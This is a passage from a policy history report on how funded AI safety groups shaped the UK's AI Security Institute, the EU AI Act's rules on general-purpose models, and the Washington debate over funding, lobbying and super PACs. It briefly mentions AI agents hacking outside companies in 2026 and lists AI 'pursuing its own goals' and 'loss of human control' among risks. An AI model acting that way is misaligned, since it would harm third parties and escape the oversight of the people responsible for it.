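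Critics also complained that the summit had a narrow guest list and too much talk of doom. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, acknowledged the complaints but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. A commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* recalled worries that the government leaned too far towards effective altruists, but found that the programme left a lot of room for discussion in practice. The taskforce's demonstrations at the summit covered misuse and harm to society as well as loss of control.

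### Other reasons for the change of course

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after Sunak took office, and it had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. Any British government would probably have had to respond. Sunak's government responded first with a white paper in March that called specific rules for such models premature, and then with a taskforce designed mainly for growth. ChatGPT's release explains why ministers paid attention to AI, but not why they turned to safety between April and June.

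Warnings from scientists and company heads fit those dates better. Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of deep learning, left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. On 30 May he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, which was part of the funded network, published the statement. But Hinton did not owe his reputation to the network's grants, and ministers were more likely to listen to him than to a small non-profit.

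Sunak's own interest also mattered. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a meeting in May 2023 at which he surprised the three company heads by asking about risks, and got them to promise access to new models before release. Two people told TIME that he asked the company heads why they had signed the statement. But TIME places the meeting about three weeks before a speech on 12 June, which would be roughly a week before the statement came out. Sunak may have seen the statement in advance, or the two people may have confused two separate events.

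After Hogarth's appointment, the taskforce may have influenced Sunak in turn. In September it warned against letting AI companies mark "their own homework", and Sunak used the same phrase in a speech seven weeks later. The phrase is common in Britain, so this is only weak evidence. In the same speech Sunak refused to "rush to regulate", although Hogarth had argued before his appointment that regulation might be warranted.

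### How London differed from Washington

In London, the network mainly supplied people who knew how to test models to a public body that barely existed when they arrived. People from CSET and RAND in Washington joined or advised a government that already had large security agencies, and much of their work concerned China. Sunak's team wanted China at the summit, against the wishes of hawks in his own party, because they thought an agreement without it would mean much less.

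The British state also covered a larger share of the costs. TIME put the £100 million at $127 million, more than Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET combined and about ten times the budget of the American safety institute. The taskforce's spending went through the technology department's accounts. The secondment of the Collective Intelligence Project's two co-founders may have been an exception, since the announcement did not state who would pay them.

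The institute had expertise but little power. According to TIME, officials asked AI companies for their models' weights but dropped the request when the companies firmly resisted. Both sides then agreed that British testers could use the models on the companies' computers, without the companies keeping logs of the tests. Testers could not enter secret information, so they asked, for example, about a harmless virus to learn whether a model could help with a dangerous one. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. It often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them.

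Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised the institute for working as fast as a start-up. Anthropic had an interest in good relations with the institute, which tested its models, but Clark could also judge the work better than most people.

### The institute in 2026

The government has since brought the institute closer to its security services. When ministers renamed it, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth.

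In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. He also created a new AI Taskforce to run overall AI strategy. Ilott, who directed the first taskforce, leads the new one, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

The AI Security Institute studies what AI models can do and tests ways to reduce the risks. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. It has also run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people.

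The institute depends much less on the funded network than it did in 2023. The Treasury pays for it, and its recent leaders have come from outside that network. The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* names Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director in early 2026. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are now its directors. Leung had become its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, but gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She remains as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Many of the institute's researchers may still have come from funded organisations, but the announcements since 2023 do not give their previous employers.

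The institute's dependence on AI companies has proved harder to reduce. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME in 2025 that a voluntary system made it hard to avoid needing to stay on good terms with them. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grew. At the end of November the institute wrote to Burnham that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it, according to BriefTea's *Burnham pushes 2027 AI safety deal after DWP cyber attack*, a summary of a BBC report.

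## Advocacy on general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act, from drafts and lobbying records

People from funded organisations joined or advised a new government body in London, while similar groups in Brussels mostly lobbied from outside for a binding law. The European Union's AI Act went through many drafts between April 2021 and December 2023, so outsiders can compare the groups' requests with the drafts that followed.

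The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament each agree on their own version. The three bodies then negotiate a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. A different country chairs the Council every six months and writes its drafts.

The most contested part of the Act concerned general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. In April 2021 the Commission proposed to regulate AI mainly by its use. Systems for hiring or policing, for example, would count as "high-risk" and face strict requirements. The proposal had no rules for a language model that other companies could adapt to these or other uses.

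### The funded groups and their donors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published proposals at several stages of the negotiations. It also organised the pause letter that Ian Hogarth signed before he chaired the British taskforce. FLI shares many of Open Philanthropy's worries about AI, but its large endowment came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, so it could act without Open Philanthropy's approval.

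FLI told the EU's transparency register that it spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and fees for the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026). Negotiators had agreed on the Act the year before, so the figure is only a rough guide to what FLI spent while they were writing it.

The Future Society, a smaller non-profit based in Boston, had a total budget of €1,990,992 in 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of the group's register entry. Its largest donor, DALHAP Investments, gave €750,000. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave €377,000, FLI €365,000 (about 18% of the budget), the Laidir Foundation €274,000 and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation €155,000. As with Horizon, the Silicon Valley foundation's money could have come from almost anyone, including Open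 Philanthropy's donors.

The register does not show how much of this The Future Society spent on lobbying, because non-commercial organisations have not had to declare that since September 2021. It reported four people working on EU policy, equivalent to two full-time staff. According to Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, comparing a non-profit's total budget with a company's lobbying budget is misleading.

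FLI's figure is fairer to compare because it covers only advocacy. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) put the technology sector's yearly EU lobbying budget at €113 million, about 250 times FLI's figure. Both figures also cover work on other laws. Corporate Europe Observatory was not neutral, since it campaigns against corporate lobbying and later signed a joint letter with FLI, but it obtained many of the internal documents that show what companies wanted.

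### Early requests and the first Council texts

Researchers at Cambridge University and the Polytechnic University of Valencia raised the problem of regulating general-purpose AI in August 2021, before any draft of the law mentioned it. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) wrote that if, for example, a company adapted a general language model for use in courts or hospitals, the proposal did not make clear whether that company or the model's original developer had to meet the requirements. They "strongly" recommended that the Commission work out how to regulate high-risk uses of such systems before the systems became dominant. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critic of the US-China race narrative, was one of the six authors.

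FLI published its own paper the same month. According to a reader's summary, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, FLI wanted companies to assess all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuses.

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, went against the advocates by proposing an Article 52a that would exempt general-purpose systems from the Act unless someone put them to a regulated use. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the Council's reasoning that such systems had no "intended purpose" in the law's sense. The proposal, the Council's first response to the issue, cleared up the ambiguity the Cambridge group had found, but it placed the whole burden on the company that adapted the model.

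Participants in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about regulating general-purpose AI. One was glad that an important government was considering rules for general AI at all. Another thought no regulation was better than inappropriate regulation. A third wanted developers to check whether customers were using their models for high-risk purposes, and favoured certification or a light assessment over anything more onerous. None of the three seemed to know of a coordinated campaign at this point.

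France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed its predecessor's approach. Its May 2022 draft replaced Article 52a with new Articles 4a to 4c and applied some of the Act's duties to general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

FLI published its own version of Articles 4a to 4c that same month. In Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), it asked for the following:

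- Developers would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible.
- They would assess foreseeable misuse, look regularly for new risks and register their systems in an EU database.
- An outside body would check each developer's quality management and technical documents before the system went on sale.

FLI wrote that France was already considering moving the rules to Article 4a, so the matching article numbers may not reflect FLI's influence. FLI also borrowed wording from the Slovenian officials' draft for its definition of a general-purpose system. The French draft was weaker than FLI's in an important respect, because developers would assess themselves. FLI and France agreed that the original developer should carry some responsibility. FLI may have encouraged France to take that position, but the drafts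 are not enough to establish that it did.

Others shared FLI's idea. FLI credited much of its argument to ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI, and noted that Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament (MEP), had suggested a version of FLI's definition. In June, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) made the case on behalf of both FLI and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The Greens and the Left in Parliament went further than FLI, proposing to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk.

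### Resistance from technology companies

Documents released under freedom of information laws show how companies responded. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns 2023) quotes Google telling the Commission that the French draft "completely shifts the burden" to the makers of general-purpose AI. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, that the Act needed no special section on such systems. The US government told the Czechs in a paper that the proposed duties would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible to meet.

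BSA, a software industry group that Microsoft helped create, organised a letter warning that the rules would hurt small companies. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, advised its members not to sign. It saw no benefit for them in exempting the largest developers, because smaller companies would then have to do the compliance work. FLI made the same argument, though the alliance also had its own commercial reasons for believing it.

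Companies also had more meetings. By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 1,012 lobby meetings about AI, including 28 with Google and 14 with Microsoft. The consumer group BEUC had 18 and European Digital Rights had 11. Neither FLI nor The Future Society was among the ten organizations with the most meetings. However, most MEPs did not have to report their meetings, and the rules did not cover their assistants, who do much of the drafting.

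In its final position of December 2022, the Council said some requirements for high-risk systems should also apply to general-purpose ones, but left the Commission to decide which after a consultation and an impact assessment. That would have delayed the rules by at least a year and a half. The text also exempted developers that told customers not to use their systems for anything high-risk, unless the developers had good reason to expect misuse. FLI had wanted firm duties written into the law itself, so it got little beyond the principle that general-purpose systems should be regulated.

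### ChatGPT and Parliament's position

In March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to classify systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities. MEPs recorded 67 meetings about AI that month, more than in any other month of the year up to October.

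Parliament settled on a narrower text in June. Its new Article 28b covered "foundation models", a Stanford University paper's term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers would have to show they had dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of systems that generate text or images would also have to label the output as AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

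FLI had asked developers to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse" a year earlier. But the phrase comes from product safety law, as FLI pointed out, and lawyers in Parliament would have known it. Nothing in FLI's 2022 paper resembles the duties on copyright and the environment, which better match other campaigners' concerns.

Some of those campaigners had little sympathy for effective altruism. Timnit Gebru, one of its best-known critics, signed a policy brief with researchers from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere that urged the EU to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and not to exempt its original developers. According to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, 57 organisations and individuals supported the brief. Gebru had lost her job at Google after writing about the harms of large language models, and her belief that developers should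 be held responsible did not depend on donors concerned with distant catastrophes.

### The revolt of November 2023 and the final deal

In July, FLI set out its requests for the trilogues in *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023). It wanted the duties Parliament had proposed to apply to all general-purpose systems, because a separate category for foundation models might encourage developers to change how they sold their products to avoid the rules. It also asked for an independent EU agency and for "know your customer" checks, in which developers would find out what their customers were doing with a model and could cut off access.

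By October the negotiators were discussing a tiered system, with the strictest rules for "very capable foundation models". The Future Society had recommended tiers in September, and it estimated that about ten companies would fall into the top one. It met members of commissioners' private offices three times in October and November to discuss the Act. But large companies also wanted to confine the rules to a few models. Google had written in early September that the law should cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft made a similar argument on 13 October, days before the tiers became public. Google opposed the top tier when it saw the details.

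Companies had far better access to the Commission than civil society or academics did. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and lobbyists in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meta gave governments a 134-page table that set its own wording beside the three official versions of each article.

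In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. France had brought general-purpose AI into the Council's text 18 months earlier, but it now had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, had helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies complained of disproportionate costs. One of Mistral's main investors was Eric Schmidt, who later gave money to CSET. Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, and for a few weeks it looked as if the Act might fail.

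FLI was one of a dozen organisations that signed a letter urging negotiators not to rely on voluntary codes for general-purpose models. The other signatories included a trade union federation, civil liberties groups and Corporate Europe Observatory. Avaaz, the online campaign group that published the letter, said nearly 240,000 Europeans supported them.

The December 2023 deal kept binding rules for general-purpose models. All developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them and follow EU copyright law, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. Fortune explains that the law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order.

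| Subject | FLI, July 2023 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All general-purpose systems | Systems that may have high-risk uses | Foundation models | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful |
| Assessment | By an outside body before release | By the developer | By the developer, with independent experts | By the developer |
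| Customer checks | Compulsory | None | None | None |
| Opt-out for developers that forbid high-risk uses | Remove it | Included | None | None for duties on models |
| EU enforcement body | Independent agency | Advisory board | AI Office | AI Office inside the Commission |

FLI got broad coverage and an end to the opt-out, but not outside assessment or customer checks, the two requests that would have constrained developers most. Neither its 2022 nor its 2023 paper proposed a compute threshold, so the one in the law is not evidence of FLI's influence. The negotiators could have taken the idea from Biden's executive order, signed less than six weeks earlier.

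### What ChatGPT would have produced anyway

The EU was already planning some rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release. According to the Council of the EU (2022), the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Council's text on 18 November 2022, 12 days before the release, and the text then went to ministers unchanged. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI in the AI Act*, which discussed GPT-3 and image generators but not ChatGPT, already described the issue as hotly debated.

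However, those rules were weak and some way off. The most obvious reason they became stronger is ChatGPT, whose popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. MEPs could hardly have passed an AI law in 2023 that ignored the AI product their voters were using, and consumer and digital rights groups would have objected to such a law even if FLI had never existed.

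The publicity around ChatGPT did not by itself determine what the Act said. In February 2023, more than two months after ChatGPT's release, Schyns still expected lawmakers to postpone the question of general-purpose AI. Funded groups had been preparing legal text since 2021, when a few sentences in a consultation response could still get noticed, and they may have helped make developer responsibility a familiar idea before the issue became urgent. They may also have helped direct the strictest duties at the most powerful models, though the companies' lobbying favored this too.

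### Product safety instead of national security

FLI framed most of its requests as matters of product safety and fair markets. It wanted an outside body to approve a model before its maker could attach the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU standards. It compared AI to civil aviation, where deaths had fallen and passenger numbers had risen under strict rules. It told European politicians that exempting developers, most of them American, would leave small European companies to pay for others' mistakes.

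The Act regulates products sold in the EU's single market and does not apply to military AI, so the arguments about chips and deterrence that worked in Washington would have been of little use. FLI did raise security in 2023, when it warned that AI could help non-state groups make chemical, biological and cyber weapons. In 2022 it had relied more on concerns about bias and privacy, and on the example of a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide.

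In Brussels, opponents of strict rules invoked the rivalry with China. Days after the Commission published its proposal, Microsoft asked for a meeting about where the Act would leave Europe compared with the United States and "especially China, where AI is less regulated". Funded groups in Washington had tried to win attention for safety by linking it to competition with China, while their counterparts in Brussels had to argue against people who claimed that this competition left no room for safety rules.

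### The code of practice and enforcement

The Act states developers' duties in general terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies an easier way to show that they are obeying the law. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who had advised the British taskforce, and GovAI's Markus Anderljung. These appointments gave people with ties to the funded network a more direct part in writing European rules than FLI had as a lobbyist.

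Companies and the US government pressed for a weaker AI Code of Practice. Meta called an early draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object. In March 2025, MEPs who had worked on the Act, including Benifei, protested that the drafters were making important duties voluntary.

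The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Its safety chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, requires companies to consider four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The list omits discrimination, although rights groups had campaigned about it for years. The list is closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns in 2016 than anything in the early drafts of the Act. Still, 13 experts wrote the code with comments from hundreds of organisations, and by 2025 the leading AI companies were already testing their models for several of these dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused.

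The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, which FLI publishes, explains that the AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Companies that refuse to provide information or allow an evaluation face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. FLI had wanted an outside body to approve models before release. The EU instead lets developers release a model on their own assessment, and officials can intervene afterwards.

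Big technology companies are still trying to limit how officials use that power. *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) reports that they spend €73 million a year on lobbying in the EU and increasingly oppose enforcement of its digital rules, in line with the Trump administration.

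## How Washington's AI debate reacted, from press, congressional and campaign records

People in Washington argued about who was paying AI policy advisers as well as about policy itself, while the debate in Brussels was mainly about what the AI Act should require. The argument over funding grew sharply in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, its investigation of the Horizon fellows and Open Philanthropy's other grants.

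Critics with very different politics took up the story. The New American, a right-wing magazine, repeated the charge that the rules Open Philanthropy favoured would protect a few rich companies. Naked Capitalism, a blog critical of Silicon Valley, complained in *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) that the story was getting too little attention. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although it had published the fellows' names and hosts.

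*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), published a week after Politico's article, put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risks at more than $330 million. It also described new groups funded from other sources. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an effective altruist student group at Harvard, was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute relied on anonymous donors from technology and finance. Its founder, Daniel Colson, had once worked to spread effective altruist student groups to every college, but was distancing himself from the movement after Sam Bankman-Fried's arrest. Critics of "the network" therefore often meant more than Open Philanthropy's grantees.

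### Whether distant dangers crowded out present harms

Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, told Politico that talk of extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said Congress has little patience for technology, so reformers "get one shot" before it moves on. If he was right, a hearing about future systems could take up time that Congress would not later give to the problems Raji listed.

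RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. CSET's Tessa Baker pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said many of its grantees did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe.

Berger and Oehlsen later wrote that one of the funder's principles was to support people who disagree. They cited two groups it had funded whose papers gave conflicting evidence on whether language models help people make biological weapons. The funder had also given the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk. These are real disagreements, but they concern the size of the catastrophic risks, whereas Raji was asking whether other problems deserved more attention. Berger and Oehlsen's essay gives her some support on that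 question, because they wrote that they often found proposed rules on smaller-scale harms too restrictive and were typically sceptical of regulation that would not reduce the worst risks.

The best available count of government documents does not fit the stronger version of the charge. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. They recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it set out detailed measures against them.

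| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

More than twice as many documents mentioned discrimination as mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, the danger that critics mocked as science fiction. More documents mentioned dangerous capabilities than AI pursuing its own goals, but that category includes people misusing AI for hacking or weapons. Workers have more reason to complain, since only seven documents contained detailed measures on jobs and inequality.

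The count by Hung and colleagues has limits. It shows no trend over time, so privacy and discrimination might have received even more attention without the grants. It also gives a minor bill the same weight as Biden's 2023 order, whose direct duties on AI developers concerned security. The researchers used an AI model to classify the documents, which came from an archive that CSET runs.

If anything drew attention away from everyday harms, it was more likely national security than extinction. National security came up in 415 of the documents, health care in 170 and finance in 93, even though a panel of experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. But the archive leaves out general laws, which already regulate banks and hospitals heavily.

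*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the harms reported in 16,312 news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a related six-country study by the same researchers, found that right-leaning American outlets reported most on misuse by malicious actors, and left-leaning ones on social, economic and environmental harm. The researchers could not collect most paywalled articles, many of which congressional staff read.

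Psychological evidence supports the same conclusion. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. The finding may not extend to a senator's staff, who, unlike survey respondents, have to choose which bill to write first.

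In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues judged the distraction argument largely unsupported. One of their examples is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Uuk had a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied for strict rules in Brussels. But the California example is a good one, and they conceded that some trade-offs between present and future risks probably exist.

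### Whether regulation would favour large laboratories

Raji feared that the licences proposed by Senator Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley would entrench a few companies. People at funded institutions had also asked for licences, including Matheny and Paul Scharre of CNAS, whose work Open Philanthropy had supported in 2020. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked for them as well, which made licensing look like it would benefit incumbents. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the funder, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

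Levine had replied that strict rules would mainly burden the richest companies, while Venkatasubramanian expected limits on who could work on "risky" AI to help today's leading companies. They could both be right, depending on the rule. A duty to report very large training runs doesn't burden a start-up until it can afford one, whereas a licence could stop it from ever competing at that level.

Not all of the industry wanted regulation. In 2024, Politico described a loosely coordinated counter-campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later, as co-chair of the House's AI task force, he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Lieu shared the safety groups' concern, whether or not they had prompted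 it, but they had not secured his support for a law.

By 2026 critics had turned the charge mainly against Anthropic. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argued that the company needed AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue kept growing very fast. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the New York Post that a company benefits from regulation that hinders its competitors. Anthropic could probably bear the cost of new rules more easily than a small rival. But the export controls of June 2026, the closest thing to a licensing regime so far, led to the withdrawal of two of Anthropic's own models. Congress has not passed a licensing law, so nobody has been able to measure whether one would protect the leading companies.

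### The partisan turn

In 2024 Ted Cruz questioned Matheny about RAND's staff and its role in Biden's executive order. By 2026 Republican criticism had moved beyond particular grants to the beliefs of the effective altruism movement. According to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026), President Trump largely dismissed worries about AI as fearmongering, which put him at odds with both Congress and industry leaders.

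That September a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The second phrase is a hostile description of the movement's belief in impartiality, and it has little to do with whether CSET's figures on chipmaking equipment were right.

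The memo placed Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement and called his ties to it "the Anthropic knot". He had old ties to Open Philanthropy, but he denies being an effective altruist. In 2025 his sister Daniela told Wired that she did not identify with the term either.

Trump's allies cast Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism", a label that suggests a fringe belief that AI will destroy humanity. But Amodei sells AI and mainly asks for safeguards. The label also doesn't distinguish him from his competitors, since Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. Curi and Caputo's sources said Amodei's politics made him an easy target. Some Democrats also disliked the movement, including a donor with money in an AI company who called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

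RAND came under attack again that month. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety groups to a "censorship industry" and criticised METR, which tests AI models, for working with RAND. Politico had worried about RAND's private donors, whereas the foundation objected that RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government. The report's main evidence of a link to censorship was that an adviser to an OpenAI programme had once proposed restrictions on Trump's Facebook account, which shows little about METR or RAND.

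In the Washington Examiner, Crozier (2026) made a narrower claim about money, reporting in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic backed organisations warning about AI. Such funding matters when a group presents itself as independent, and it extends to the press. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which he described as close to the safety movement, would spend $10 million by the end of 2027. Berger and Oehlsen had listed good journalism about AI among the work they valued. But Anthropic's allies do not necessarily share its aims, and Moskovitz, for one, wants the company to slow down.

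### From think tanks to elections

In August 2025, opponents of AI regulation launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. It had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

By October 2026 the group was struggling and reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Conway regretted giving, his spokesman said, and Brockman had withdrawn $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. The group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had just over $20 million left. That total is about half of what the group had announced, so some of the money was probably pledged but never given.

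Groups that wanted more regulation had raised substantial sums by then. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two donations, the second in late July.

| Group | Aim | Sums reported by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Less regulation | $28.4 million spent, over $20 million left |
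| Public First Action | AI safeguards | $40 million received from Anthropic |
| Tomorrow Together | AI safety | $4 million in announced spending |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI safety | $1.65 million in new donations, $1.2 million spent |

The table mixes money raised with money spent, so it cannot show which side spent more. Earle found in mid-September that Public First Action had kept most of its money in reserve. AI was also a small part of the election. Shultz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that Musk alone had given at least $276 million since July to help Republicans.

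Most of the figures come from Hashim and Irwin's news site, Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds. Hashim acknowledged reports that the site's coverage had helped fuel the protests at OpenAI. The spending totals come from official filings, but the view that Leading the Future had bet against the voters is Hashim's, and he is close to the group's opponents.

In the race for New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, while groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million to help him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, but Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

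This money was separate from the grants that built CSET and Horizon. Anthropic is a company with its own interests, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported that Amodei also donated personally. But voters and politicians who already saw AI safety as one network had little reason to distinguish a think tank's donors from a super PAC's.

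### Whether the security framing protected the institutions

CSET and RAND made their case to security officials in terms both parties could accept, and those arguments have lasted better than the institutions' reputation for neutrality. Chip controls still have supporters in both parties. Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act and the November 2026 limits on rented chips both came from Republicans, although the Trump administration had allowed some sales to China.

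Concern about AI safety spread too. According to Hashim and Irwin, the new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report in October 2026 on risks from AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also ordered a system for reporting incidents, similar to what Arnold and Toner had proposed in a 2021 CSET brief, though the hacking incidents of 2026 are a more obvious cause than the brief.

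Politicians can adopt a security argument without trusting the people who first made it. That helps the policy survive, but it doesn't protect a think tank whose former staff served in Biden's White House. The chip controls may have hurt CSET with some Republicans by tying its best-known people to the Biden administration. The damage was far from complete, since by late 2025 Horizon had placed more fellows with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats.

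Berger and Oehlsen wanted to keep AI safety out of party politics and called attempts to frame it in partisan terms a mistake, but the funder could not make everyone who shared its concerns do the same. Public First Action gave $3 million each to a group backing Bores and a group backing Scott Wiener, a California Democrat. In July, Baeza Garcia reported that Public First Action had also started a project to win over conservatives. Shultz found that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, had begun giving to Republican causes. Many Republicans had formed a view of Anthropic before these efforts began.

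### Private persuasion

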